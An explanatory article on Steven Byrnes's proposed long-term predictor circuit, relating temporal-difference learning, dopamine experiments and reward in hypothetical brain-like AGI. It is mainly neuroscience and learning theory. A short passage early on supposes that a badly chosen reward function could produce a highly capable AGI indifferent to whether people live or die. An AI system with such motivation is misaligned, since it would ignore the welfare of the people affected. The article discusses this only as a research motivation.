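# Steven Byrnes's long-term predictor: temporal-difference learning, dopamine and motivation in brain-like AGI

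## What is the long-term predictor meant to explain?

The long-term predictor is a hypothetical brain circuit. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposed it in 2022 to explain how a body prepares for events that are still minutes away. An animal digests faster if its enzymes are already flowing when a meal begins, and its muscles are readier for a lion if its heart is already racing when the lion comes into view. People notice this in themselves when their mouths water before they bite into a cracker, or when they get nervous before the dentist picks up the drill.

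In Byrnes's picture, the genome builds innate circuits that control digestive enzymes, heart rate and stress hormones, and these circuits react to simple bodily facts such as food in the mouth. The information that lunch is ten minutes away is in a separate model of the world, which the animal learns over its lifetime. Someone riding a bus to a restaurant has good reason to start making enzymes, but no gene specifies "restaurant", so the genome cannot connect an innate circuit to the neurons that have come to represent one.

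Byrnes proposes a learned predictor between the two. It takes the animal's current thoughts, plans and sensations as input and estimates one fixed quantity, such as how much enzyme to produce. The innate circuit usually acts on that estimate, but overrides it when food, or a long absence of food, shows it to be wrong. He thinks the brain has many such predictors side by side, and that one of them estimates how good or bad the current plan is, which makes it central to motivation.

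### Brain-like AGI and the question of motivation

Byrnes earned a doctorate in physics at Berkeley, spent six years at Draper, a research laboratory in the Boston area, and moved to AI safety in 2021. He now works at the Astera Institute, whose profile page, *Steve Byrnes*, describes him as working "mostly via thinking about neuroscience and algorithms". The long-term predictor is therefore a synthesis of other people's experiments.

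The long-term predictor appears in the fifth of the fifteen posts in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do every kind of intelligent work that people can do, including completing long projects without help. Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a hypothetical AGI that learns and makes decisions by principles similar to the human brain's. This excludes large language models. He argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation, whereas the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning, and that good behaviour in language models is therefore poor evidence about brain-like AGI.

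Motivation matters because programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to write a reward function, the code that scores how well things are going while the system learns. Byrnes thinks the human counterpart is a set of innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. He holds that all human desires, including compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from those drives. He compares this with the game-playing program MuZero, which would make random moves forever if its reward function always returned zero, and would not develop an interest in justice on its own.

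A badly chosen reward function could then produce an AGI that is very capable and does not care whether people live or die. Byrnes writes that no one knows what code would prevent this. It would help to know how a few built-in signals lead to desires for particular things, such as getting out of debt. The long-term predictor is part of his account of how this happens.

### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

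Byrnes divides the brain by whether its parts learn from scratch, meaning that they start life with random settings and useless outputs and become useful only through experience. In the third post, *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, he groups the parts that do into a Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He calls the remainder, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem because it sends training signals to the Learning Subsystem. It also contains the species' built-in rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold. A squirrel and a human may have broadly similar learning algorithms in the cortex, but their brainstems reward different things, such as burying nuts in the squirrel's case.

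The wiring problem follows from this division, and Byrnes illustrates it with mice. A dark blob expanding in the upper part of a mouse's visual field often means a bird of prey, and an innate circuit makes the mouse run. The mouse's visual cortex may well develop neurons that respond to such blobs, but which neurons do so depends on what the individual animal learns, so the genome cannot wire them to the running-away circuit in advance. Instead, the mouse relies on a second, innate visual system in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, to detect the blobs. An innate detector works for birds of prey, which have threatened mice for a very long time, but not for debt or soy sauce.

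Byrnes lists the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker as likely opponents of the idea that most of the brain learns from scratch, and the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter. One reader objected that newborn opossums climb into the mother's pouch and find a teat after a gestation of under two weeks, which seemed too elaborate for a reflex and too early for learning. Byrnes replied that the newborns might only need to follow a smell and turn at obstacles, and pointed to infant rats that suckled normally after surgeons had removed the cortex.

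I doubt this dispute matters much here, because the puzzle about lunch requires only that *some* useful concepts are learned, and even a firm believer in innate mental modules would be unlikely to posit one for restaurants. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk article from outside the debate by a researcher who had argued in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialised training goals, calls Byrnes's two-part scheme a "remarkable synthesis".

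### Predicting a fraction of a second ahead

The proposal builds on a simpler device, the short-term predictor, which is the subject of Byrnes's fourth post, *The short-term predictor*. Suppose a golfer often hears someone shout "Fore!" and half a second later is hit in the face by a ball. The golfer will soon flinch at the shout without deciding to.

The circuit behind that flinch has an output, a context and a supervisory signal. The output is the command to flinch. The context is all the signals the circuit can use as input, including the shout, the sight of a swinging club, the knowledge that this is a golf course, and many that have nothing to do with flying balls. The supervisory signal, which here comes from the blow to the face, arrives after the fact and indicates what the output should have been. The learning algorithm adjusts the circuit until the output predicts the supervisory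 signal a short time ahead, say 0.3 seconds.

A very crude version of the algorithm only needs to track which context lines tend to fire 0.3 seconds before the supervisor does and strengthen their connections to the output. In the brain, this would be a three-factor learning rule, in which the strength of a synapse changes with the activity of three neurons (context, output and supervisor) and their relative timing. Irrelevant context does no harm, because it doesn't predict the blow and the algorithm ends up ignoring it.

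This is supervised learning, because the correction specifies what the output should have been. In reinforcement learning, the learner receives only a score, which can show that something went wrong but not what to change, so it needs trial and error. Byrnes expects that evolution used supervised learning wherever a suitable signal exists.

A hardwired flinch would have the advantage of working from birth, while a learner has to be hit in the face by a few balls first. But a learner can use cues that no ancestor ever met, such as the low ceiling of a particular cave. It can also use learned concepts as cues, which is how it avoids the wiring problem. The genome has to specify only where the output goes and where the supervisory signal comes from. Learning then connects "I am playing golf" to "flinch", wherever in the cortex the golf concept is represented.

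But a warning of 0.3 seconds is useless for lunch. Byrnes lets the predictor predict further ahead by feeding its output back, so that its later output can serve as its supervisory signal. Computer scientists had already used a closely related method for decades.

### Reward, value and the temporal-difference error

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it has just done. Rewards often come late, which makes it hard to tell which step was a mistake. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze, for example, may not reach the dead end until many steps later. Programs usually handle this by learning a value function, an estimate of how well things will go from the current point on. Researchers also call the value function the critic, in contrast to the actor, the part that chooses what to do.

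Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a way to acquire such an estimate without waiting for the final outcome. Each estimate moves towards the one that follows it, on the grounds that the later estimate rests on more information. Sutton (1988) traces the method to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier one. In the textbook form, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give in their chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* (2018), the error is

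δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation a moment ago and s′ is the situation now. V(s) is the older estimate of all the reward still to come, V(s′) is the newer one, and r is the reward received in between. The discount factor γ, from 0 to 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The TD error δ is positive when things have turned out better than the older estimate implied, and negative when worse. The program then adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

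Sutton and Barto give the example of a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a trip of 30 minutes. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining, and the driver now expects another 35. The quantity to predict is time, so r is the 5 minutes just spent, and with γ set to 1 the error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10. The driver can correct the first estimate at that point, before driving home. The later errors are −5 for a clear highway, +5 for a slow truck, +3 for the crawl behind it, and 0 for the last street. All five errors add up to 13 minutes, the difference between the first estimate of 30 and the actual 43.

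The predicted quantity doesn't have to be something good for the arithmetic to work. It can be a number of minutes, and Byrnes wants to use the same arithmetic for digestive enzymes as well as for value.

### Dopamine in the monkey experiments

The main evidence that brains do anything of this kind comes from recordings of neurons that release dopamine, a signalling chemical, in the midbrains of alert monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) summarises the results. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. Several days later, when the monkey had learned the task, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and received no juice,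 their firing fell well below its resting rate when the juice would normally have arrived, more than a second after the light.

The TD formula reproduces this pattern. If a drop of juice is worth 1 and γ is 1, we can assume that a trained monkey expects 1 once the light is on and 0 before that, since it cannot foresee the light.

| Event | r | V(s′) | V(s) | δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
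| Unexpected juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | burst |
| Light that predicts juice | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | burst |
| Juice after the light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no change |
| Juice fails to come | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | drop below resting rate |

Simpler explanations don't fit at least one row. If the neurons only registered reward, they would respond to juice on every trial. If they registered any kind of surprise, they would fire more when an expected drop was missing, but they fire less. Timing also matters, since the neurons responded again to fully expected juice when it came half a second earlier or later than usual.

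According to The Transmitter's *What is intelligence*, Peter Dayan and Read Montague were postdocs in Terry Sejnowski's laboratory at the Salk Institute when they saw the recordings from Wolfram Schultz's group and recognised a TD signal in them. Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals rejected the first paper on the primate data seven times before it was published as Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996).

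Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that the idea left some things unexplained. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce the same bursts, so the signal seemed to concern only good things. Nobody knew how the brain keeps track of the time since the light. They also worried about relying on a single number. An animal that learns only that things went better than expected, but not what was better, might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They thought realistic behaviour would need signals with many components.

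Byrnes's array of predictors, each with its own teaching signal, could supply these, but the monkey recordings do not support that part of his proposal. Each response appeared in 55 to 80% of the neurons, and different neurons behaved much alike, as one would expect from a single broadcast signal. The recordings are relevant to only one predictor in the array, the value function, and later work has complicated even that interpretation.

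### How the post has changed

Byrnes published the series weekly from January 2022 and has revised it several times since. In July 2024 he rewrote the neuroanatomy in the fifth post, saying he had been "really confused about lots of things in 2022". He cut a long anatomical discussion, much of which he now considered incorrect. He also cut most of a passage on different kinds of dopamine neurons, after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that one of the studies it relied on had another explanation.

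The later changes concern how Byrnes explains the circuit, whose basic rules are the same in the July 2024 text, *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, as in the current one. Many readers had struggled to follow those rules, and in January 2026, prompted by criticism from Eli Tyre, he added a new introduction to what the predictor learns and when. In May he rewrote the comparison with reinforcement learning after comments from Rif A. Saurous. He now describes the circuit as a kind of hybrid between TD learning and supervised learning, instead of "closely related" to TD learning as in 2024. In June he added an explanation of why the brain should sometimes suspend the learning altogether. For example, if a phone alarm interrupts someone halfway through a piece of algebra, the brain shouldn't learn from the interruption, because the alarm may be bad news but isn't evidence against the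 algebra.

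## How does a predictor that looks a fraction of a second ahead come to predict minutes ahead?

Byrnes explains the long-term predictor with a toy circuit that controls digestive enzymes. A short-term predictor takes in the context and outputs the rate at which the body should make enzymes. This output goes to a two-way switch in the Steering Subsystem. The switch's output sets the actual rate, and a copy of it returns to the predictor as the supervisory signal.

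Innate circuitry sets the switch. Most of the time the switch is in defer-to-predictor mode, where the predictor's output determines how much enzyme the body makes and also returns to the predictor as the correct answer. The circuitry switches to override mode in two cases. If the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, the circuitry signals the body to make more. If the animal has been making enzymes for a long time and still hasn't eaten, the circuitry signals the body to stop. Both rules use only simple facts about the body, so the genome can build them in.

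The switch is all-or-nothing only to keep the model simple. Byrnes thinks a real brain would more likely use a weighted average of the two signals.

### The error in each mode

Call the context at one moment c, and the context a fraction of a second later c′. The gap between them is the predictor's built-in look-ahead, 0.3 seconds in Byrnes's example. The predictor's output is f(c), and the error is the difference between the supervisory signal that arrives 0.3 seconds later and that earlier output. In override mode the innate circuitry supplies a value R, so the error is

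R − f(c)

This is ordinary supervised learning. In defer-to-predictor mode the supervisory signal is whatever the predictor is outputting by then, so the error is

f(c′) − f(c)

The textbook TD error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), covers both cases. In defer-to-predictor mode there is no reward and no discounting, so r is 0 and γ is 1, which leaves f(c′) − f(c). An override leaves nothing more to predict in the current episode, so V(s′) is 0 and the error is R − f(c), where R is the reward. The circuit is therefore an undiscounted TD learner in which every override ends one episode and starts the next.

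Learning stops when the errors average out to zero. In defer-to-predictor mode, any change in the output counts as an error, and the correction goes to the older output, so training pushes the output to stay steady. Just before an override, training pushes the output towards the override's value, R. The output meets both conditions when it equals the value of the next override, however far off that override is. If the context leaves the next override uncertain, the output settles on the override's expected value. In Byrnes's example, if the override is a hundred times likelier to be 10 than 0, the predictor would output about 9.9. He thinks this fits experience, since a heart already racing in expectation of something scary still speeds up when the scary thing appears.

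The predictor learns to predict early because a jump in its output counts as an error. When the last clues arrive and the output jumps, that error pulls the earlier output towards the later one. One reader had asked why the predictor wouldn't output random numbers until those clues arrived, since any output seems to count as correct while the switch is in defer-to-predictor mode.

Sutton (1988) analysed a very similar arrangement in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. A learner makes a series of estimates of one final outcome, moves each estimate towards the next, and moves the last one towards the outcome itself. Sutton proved that in the simplest linear version the average estimate converges to the expected outcome. The proof assumes that every series eventually ends, that what happens next depends only on the current state, that the inputs for different states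 are linearly independent, and that the learning rate is small. It also assumes that the estimates don't affect the outcome, which is false for the enzyme circuit because making too many enzymes can itself bring on an order to stop.

### Ten million holidays

Suppose lunch consists of three moments: boarding the bus (A), sitting down in the restaurant (B) and picking up the sandwich (C). The food then reaches the mouth, and the innate circuitry overrides the predictor's output with a value of 10. The output starts at 0 for all three moments, and each correction removes half of the error (a learning rate of 0.5).

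First suppose that the predictor has a separate estimate for each moment. At the first lunch, it compares A with B and B with C. All three are 0, so A and B don't change. Only C is next to the override, so it rises to 5. At the second lunch, B moves halfway towards C's 5, but A still doesn't move, because B was 0 when A was corrected. A first moves at the third lunch.

| Lunches so far | Separate estimates (A, B, C) | One shared concept (A, B, C) |
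|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| 2 | 0, 2.5, 7.5 | 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.25, 5, 8.75 | 8.75, 8.75, 8.75 |

With separate estimates, information about the meal moves back only one step per lunch. Three steps are manageable, but ten minutes contain 2,000 steps of 0.3 seconds, so a person who had lunch every day would need more than five years before the bus ride affected their enzymes. Byrnes raises the same objection with a holiday that someone plans a month ahead. At 0.3 seconds a step, the person would have to go on roughly 10 million holidays before the holiday affected the estimate at the time of planning.

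Sutton describes a standard way to speed this up, which is to let each error also correct earlier estimates, by an amount that shrinks with every step back. In his experiments with short random walks, this beat the one-step version when the learner saw each sequence only once. It wouldn't help much with lunch, because even if the correction shrinks by only a tenth per step, the slowest rate he tried, almost nothing is left of it after 2,000 steps.

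Byrnes answers that the context contains more than passing sensations. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus, in the restaurant and during the first bite. If that thought alone drives the output, the predictor receives the same input at A, B and C, so the right-hand column of the table applies and the first override raises all three outputs to 5 at once. Byrnes explained to a reader that the same calculation produces the output four minutes before the override and the output 0.3 seconds before it, so learning can't change one without the other.

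The real context would mix signals that last for the whole trip with others that are specific to the bus or the sandwich. The output on the bus would still rise after the first lunch, as long as some of the correction goes to the lasting signals. Byrnes made the same point about value in *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (July 2024), with the example of walking upstairs to fetch a sweater. The view changes at every step, but the idea of putting on the sweater is there throughout. He called this a "static-ish context".

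I think this answers the objection about holidays well, though it assumes that the cortex, not the predictor, has already learned a concept of lunch and keeps it active for ten minutes. The answer also implies that, in animals, a signal should usually jump back to an early cue instead of moving gradually towards it over many trials.

Byrnes takes an example of a steady context from a book by the psychiatrist David Burns. As a schoolboy with a fear of heights, Burns stood terrified at the top of a 12-foot ladder for about 15 minutes, until the fear suddenly went away for good. In Byrnes's reading, nothing in the context changed during that time, so the fear predictors kept producing the same output and learned nothing. Then an innate circuit in the brainstem overrode them because nothing had happened, and returned heart rate and cortisol to normal. The override produced a large error, from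 which the predictors learned that heights were safe. In 2024 Byrnes described the story as "speculation piled on top of speculation", but said he thought it was right.

### Learning between overrides

Even if one override can teach the predictor about the whole trip, it helps for the predictor to learn in defer-to-predictor mode too, because contexts change and a change often carries information. For example, someone who arrives at the restaurant and finds it dark learns that they probably won't have lunch there before any innate circuit has detected the missing food.

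Sutton uses a board game to show why learning from a later estimate can be better than learning from the final result. Suppose a certain position has led to defeat in 90% of past games. A player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad one, and then happens to win. A learner that waits for the result will credit the unfamiliar position with a win, while a TD learner will mark it as bad, which is probably correct. But the TD learner can be wrong if the bad position is a winning one whenever it follows the unfamiliar position, because the TD learner judges the unfamiliar position by what usually happens from the bad one.

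A change of context can also be irrelevant, which is why Byrnes adds moments when learning switches off. In his example of the phone alarm that interrupts some algebra, suppose the thought of taking a square root had an estimated value of 6 and the thought of leaving for an appointment has a value of −2. The TD error is −8, and learning from it would make the person less inclined to take square roots, for no good reason. Setting the learning rate to zero for that moment prevents this. Byrnes calls this "TD learning with sporadic power outages", and he thinks something like it is necessary to explain how people can drop a half-finished plan, do something else, and later go back to it.

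### The next override or the sum of all rewards

With the switch, the output forecasts one event, the next override. The textbook value function instead forecasts the discounted sum of all future rewards. Replacing the switch with an adder would produce that version, because the supervisory signal would then be the reward just received plus the discounted new estimate.

The difference shows up when an experience lasts for a while. Suppose a stubbed toe produces a signal of −1 every second, for 20 seconds in one case and 40 in the other. Without discounting, the textbook value at the start is −20 in the first case and −40 in the second. With a discount factor of 0.95 per second, the values are closer, at about −13 and −17. With the switch, the value just before the pain is −1 in both cases, because the next override is −1 however many others follow it.

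For some problems the two versions agree. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, received a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game and nothing before that, so the sum of all rewards equals the next reward. The only difference is how to describe the earlier moves, which have a reward of zero in the textbook version and no reward signal in Byrnes's.

Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to the switch. He says he doesn't think of 40 seconds of toe pain as twice as bad as 20, and that five minutes later he wouldn't remember which it had been. He connects this with the peak-end rule, the finding that people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its last one. In the July 2024 text, he also argues from evolution that a brain needs some estimate of how well a course of action will serve the animal's genes, but that this estimate doesn't have to be a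 sum of rewards.

This is a weak case, because the toe example is about memory. Someone who had to choose in advance would surely prefer 20 seconds of pain to 40, and the switch alone doesn't explain that preference. Byrnes discusses a related worry, that the switch would make people short-sighted. He imagines a jelly bean that tastes good but will cause a monster to bite his arm off tomorrow. He says he wouldn't eat it because he would be thinking about tomorrow, and that thought makes the plan seem bad. But the next override after eating the jelly bean is the sweet taste. The explanation works only if the thought of the monster is in the context and already has a bad value of its own, so much of the foresight has to come from the system that produces thoughts.

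Byrnes thinks that probably neither the switch nor the adder is exactly right, and that the choice between them matters little for his larger picture. He also points out that each can be made to behave like the other if the reward is allowed to depend on the current estimate. For example, if an adder without discounting receives a reward of R minus the new estimate, it will output exactly R, as the switch would.

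### Could the loop oscillate?

A reader objected that a steady output is not the only kind that produces no error. If the predictor looks 0.3 seconds ahead and its output is a wave that repeats every 0.3 seconds, each output matches the one 0.3 seconds later. The error is always zero, so nothing in defer-to-predictor mode would correct the wave.

Byrnes agreed that the error would be zero, but didn't think the circuit would get into this state. The output depends on the context and the synapse strengths, so if the context is constant, the output can change only if the synapse strengths do. He expects them to change over many seconds, which is too slow to sustain such a wave. He added that goosebumps don't come and go several times a second.

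The reader replied that real neurons can fire rhythmically even when their input is constant, so they aren't simple functions of the context. The reader also said that overrides are rare and often brief, so a predictor that learns slowly might hardly learn at all. To the second point, Byrnes replied that Burns probably stayed at the top of the ladder for another five or ten seconds after he calmed down, which gave the synapses time to change, and that the hippocampus might replay the experience later. Byrnes would be less confident that the cure would last if Burns had left the ladder as soon as the fear stopped.

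Byrnes and the reader also disagreed about whether slow learning would make reactions slow. Byrnes argued that it wouldn't, because a golfer whose synapses changed a thousand times more slowly, but who was hit a thousand times as often, would end up with the same quick flinch. The reader pointed out that people learn to flinch from far fewer blows than that. The reader also knew of no general-purpose learning method that was both flexible enough and guaranteed to stay stable in such a loop.

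I think Byrnes is right about the toy circuit, where the output is by definition a function of the context. It is still an open question whether real neurons would behave as well, and Sutton's proof doesn't settle it because it covers only linear predictors with a small learning rate. The reader suggested that epileptic seizures might be this kind of loop running out of control. Byrnes doubted it, because seizures have many causes and can start in parts of the brain that he doesn't think make these predictions.

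### Is it still a prediction?

Another reader noticed that the output of the enzyme circuit affects which override comes next. The order to stop comes only after the body has made too many enzymes. Suppose an animal ate an hour ago, isn't thinking about food, and its circuit's output is low, at 1. That seems right for its body, but the next override will probably be the order to make more enzymes at the next meal, so an output that forecast it should be close to 10. The reader suggested that the circuit might be better described as a control system, like a thermostat, than as a predictor.

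Byrnes replied that the claim is about where learning ends up. He assumed a constant context and overrides that are always 0 or 10, and made up numbers for how often each would occur.

| Output | Next override is 0 | Next override is 10 | Expected next override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| 1.8 | 85% | 15% | 1.5 |
| 1.7 | 83% | 17% | 1.7 |

When the output is 2, the overrides average 1, so learning lowers the output. As the output falls, the body overproduces less often, so the orders to stop become rarer. An output of 1.7 is a fixed point because the overrides it leads to also average 1.7, so learning has no further effect.

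The arithmetic holds beyond his example. If a higher output always makes an order to stop more likely, and the odds change smoothly, then there is exactly one such point, and slow learning moves towards it from either side. But the output at that point is a forecast only in a limited sense, because it matches the next override on average partly by helping to cause it. Byrnes accepted this, and wondered whether "prediction" was the right word, since he had criticised other people for using it in similar ways.

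The fixed point doesn't fully resolve the reader's example. For an output of 1 to equal the expected next override, nine out of ten overrides would have to be orders to stop, which seems like a lot for an animal making hardly any enzymes, though Byrnes argued that even a small amount will sometimes be too much. Discounting, which he leaves out of the toy model for simplicity, might be a better solution, because a meal several hours away would then have little effect on the present output.

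A simulation could check some of this, but Byrnes writes that he has only worked through the algorithm in his head and has not simulated it. The reader who raised the fixed-point problem hoped to build a working model but did not promise to finish it. The closest published attempt seems to be a project by three members of the effective altruism community in Hamburg. They announced in *Brain-like AGI project aintelope* (2022) that they had built a toy world and a simple learning agent based on a first version of Byrnes's framework, and that they were keeping the code private. Their later *aintelope project update*, which covers work up to early 2024, describes experiments on faster learning and on agents with several instincts, but no test of the long-term predictor.

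## What evidence is there that the brain works this way?

Byrnes's circuit has not been simulated, so the evidence for it comes from experiments that other people ran for other purposes. They bear on three claims: that dopamine neurons send a learning signal that is something like a TD error, that different dopamine neurons train different predictors, and that each predictor forms a loop between the striatum, or a structure near it, and the Steering Subsystem. The evidence for the first claim is by far the strongest, but most of it supports TD learning in general rather than Byrnes's circuit in particular.

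### Does dopamine still look like a TD error?

If an animal has a separate estimate for each moment between a cue and a reward, the TD error should move back from the reward to the cue a little at a time. For years, experimenters looked for this gradual shift in dopamine and didn't find it. In *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (2022), Amo, Matias and colleagues found conditions in which it does occur in mice, both in the activity of dopamine neurons and in the dopamine released in the lower part of the striatum.

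This supports the textbook algorithm more than it supports Byrnes's model. If the context includes a lasting thought, his predictor's error should jump straight to the cue. But an animal that has just encountered a new cue may not have such a thought yet, so his circuit would produce a gradual shift too. Because his model is compatible with both patterns, observing either one does little to test it.

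An earlier finding is harder for Byrnes's model to explain. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (2017) reports that in mice, the dopamine response to an expected reward shrank within one session, while the response to the cue took weeks to grow. If one lasting thought drives the predictor, the errors at the cue and at the reward should always add up to the value of the reward, so one can't shrink weeks before the other grows. According to the paper, simple TD models don't easily explain the delay either.

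Evidence from rats in a changing maze is mixed. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) reports that the values of places, as measured by dopamine, spread step by step along the path a rat had just taken, as in TD learning. It also reports that values changed throughout the maze, apparently because the rat inferred them from an internal map. Byrnes doesn't need a second learning system to explain the maze-wide changes, because in his account a rat's knowledge of the maze is already part of the context.

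Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the TD account. They propose that an animal works backwards from a reward to whatever reliably came before it, and that dopamine conveys these causal associations. They ran eight tests, and in every animal the results challenged the TD model and fitted their own. If they are right, this undermines Byrnes's circuit itself as well as his comparison with textbooks, because the circuit has no mechanism for looking back more than a fraction of a second.

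The best reply comes from an experiment in which animals learned that a cue predicted reward and then received extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the animals licked less in anticipation after the original cue, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a separate cue preceded the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. This result conflicts with the causal model and with any theory that only compares how often reward comes with and without the cue.

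A TD model can explain both results if it also has suitable estimates for the time between trials. Unannounced rewards make that time more valuable, so the cue is less of an improvement on it, while announced rewards mostly add value to their own cue. Neural networks trained by TD learning developed inputs similar to the model's by themselves, so the result doesn't depend on experimenters choosing them by hand. The exchange is about TD learning in general, but it supports one of Byrnes's points, that what a TD learner predicts depends heavily on its context.

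### A temporal difference in the wiring

The most direct evidence comes from *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025), which studied the lateral nucleus accumbens, a region in the lower striatum, and the dopamine neurons connected to it. Mice smelled an odour, and on 75% of trials a light in the brain then made dopamine fibres in that region release dopamine. The mice received no actual reward. With training, dopamine began to rise at the odour and to dip when the light did not come on. The effects were small, at about 5% of the response to unexpected water.

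In the same region, neurons with one type of dopamine receptor, called D1 neurons, began to respond more strongly to the odour but did not respond to the dopamine itself. A predictor's output should behave this way, anticipating the outcome without reacting to it.

The researchers then stimulated the D1 neurons in untrained mice, using seven patterns of light. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and fell below its resting level when the stimulation stopped. The dopamine neurons were therefore responding roughly to the *change* in the striatal signal, as f(c′) − f(c) requires. In another experiment, a drug that silenced the region made dopamine neurons respond much more to expected water, but not to unexpected water, as if the mice no longer expected any.

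These results bear directly on Byrnes's version because the loop runs through the part of the brain where he puts the value function. But they also conflict with his toy circuit. During three seconds of constant stimulation, dopamine settled below its resting level, and stronger stimulation made it settle lower. A steady output produces no error in the toy circuit, whereas it produces a lasting negative error in a TD learner with discounting. Campbell and colleagues estimate a discount factor of 0.53 per second, close to one earlier estimate of 0.56, though another group's estimate was about 0.9.

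Discounting this steep would weaken Byrnes's answer to the objection about ten million holidays. Take his example of walking upstairs to fetch a sweater, and suppose that the idea of the sweater is the predictor's only input, that it stays active for 30 seconds, and that putting the sweater on produces an override of 10. Each second of waiting lowers the output f by an amount proportional to kf, where k = −ln γ, and the override raises it in proportion to 10 − f. Learning stops when the two balance:

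10 − f = 30kf, so f = 10 / (1 + 30k)

| Time the idea is active | No discounting | γ = 0.9 per second | γ = 0.53 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds (sweater) | 10 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 10 minutes (lunch) | 10 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The estimate for the sweater is still positive, which may be enough to keep someone climbing the stairs. The estimate for lunch would trigger hardly any enzyme production on the bus. So the toy model's lack of discounting matters over these lengths of time. The measured rate may not apply everywhere, since it comes from artificially stimulating one region. The estimated rates for two regions in the upper striatum were closer to 1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

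Byrnes leaves open whether dopamine carries the error or the supervisory signal itself, and says the choice doesn't matter for his purposes. The recordings fit the error better, at least for value. A neuron carrying the supervisory signal for value would keep responding to juice that the monkey expected, but the neurons in the classic recordings did not. The rats in the maze complicate this a little, because their dopamine also climbed steadily as they ran towards a reward, in proportion to the value of each place. Campbell and colleagues point to work that explains such ramps as TD errors too.

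### One large predictor and many small ones

Byrnes calls the learned part of each long-range predictor a Thought Assessor, because it scores the current thought on one fixed quantity. The largest one estimates valence, his term for how good or bad the current thought is overall. He thinks there are also dozens to hundreds of "visceral" Thought Assessors, for things like cortisol release, goosebumps and freezing in fear.

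Byrnes places nearly all of these predictors in the extended striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, the lateral septum and part of the amygdala. In 2024 he guessed that the valence predictor takes up perhaps 20% of this area in rodents, and that each visceral predictor takes up a tiny fraction of one percent. He places the visceral predictors in parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the shell (outer region) of the accumbens. Each predictor sends its output to a particular target in the Steering Subsystem and gets its teaching signal back through one or more dopamine neurons. For example, the same small group of neurons in the amygdala might cause goosebumps in everyone, though the thoughts that activate it differ from person to person.

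The loop that Campbell's group found is good evidence for Byrnes's account of valence. They suspect that the signal from the striatum reaches the dopamine neurons through inhibitory cells in the midbrain or through the ventral pallidum, a neighbouring structure. Byrnes also proposes that striatal output goes to the midbrain. But the experiment provides no evidence for the two-way switch, the distinctive part of his proposal. It also didn't cover the medial accumbens or the amygdala, where he places many of the visceral predictors.

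The anatomical evidence for hundreds of separate outputs is thinner, and Byrnes writes that he doesn't have "super-solid evidence either way". He cites Lischinsky and colleagues (2023), who studied two small groups of amygdala neurons with different embryonic origins. The two groups became active in very different circumstances and connected to different cells downstream, as he would expect, but the study covered only two groups, not hundreds. He also cites a 2008 description by Heimer and colleagues of the tangled fibres that leave this part of the brain. The tangle is consistent with hundreds of separate outputs, but also with many other arrangements.

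### Do different dopamine neurons teach different things?

Some dopamine neurons fire in bursts when something unpleasant happens, as they would if they carried the error signal for a predictor of freezing. If a mouse freezes in terror when the predictor's output was low, the output should have been higher, so the error is positive. The bursts would make no sense if every dopamine neuron signaled that things went better than expected. Verharen and colleagues (2020) discuss dopamine neurons of this kind that project to five regions. Byrnes places visceral Thought Assessors in four of them and thinks the fifth, the tail of the striatum, needs a different explanation.

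The match is suggestive, but a dopamine neuron might also fire in a burst during an unpleasant event because the event was surprising or important. To support Byrnes's account specifically, recordings would have to show a dopamine neuron tracking the error in one bodily quantity, such as cortisol, and the ones he cites don't show this.

Engelhard and colleagues (2019) found that individual dopamine neurons in mice responded to different features of a task. Byrnes connected this with visceral predictors, but dropped that idea after Daw corrected him. He now says that a model by Lee and colleagues (2024) is probably closer to his views than anything else in the literature, though not a perfect match. In that model, different dopamine neurons signal reward errors for different features of the animal's situation. This gives the model many teaching signals, as Byrnes wants, but they all concern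 reward, while his visceral signals concern things like goosebumps.

*Reward Bases* (2024) resembles Byrnes's proposal in another way. Its model learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food or sucrose, from a separate prediction error. It then weights these values by the animal's bodily state, so the total changes immediately when the animal is full. The model was designed partly to explain why different neurons respond more strongly to different types of reward, and it also reproduces how dopamine responses changed in rats that had eaten their fill of one food.

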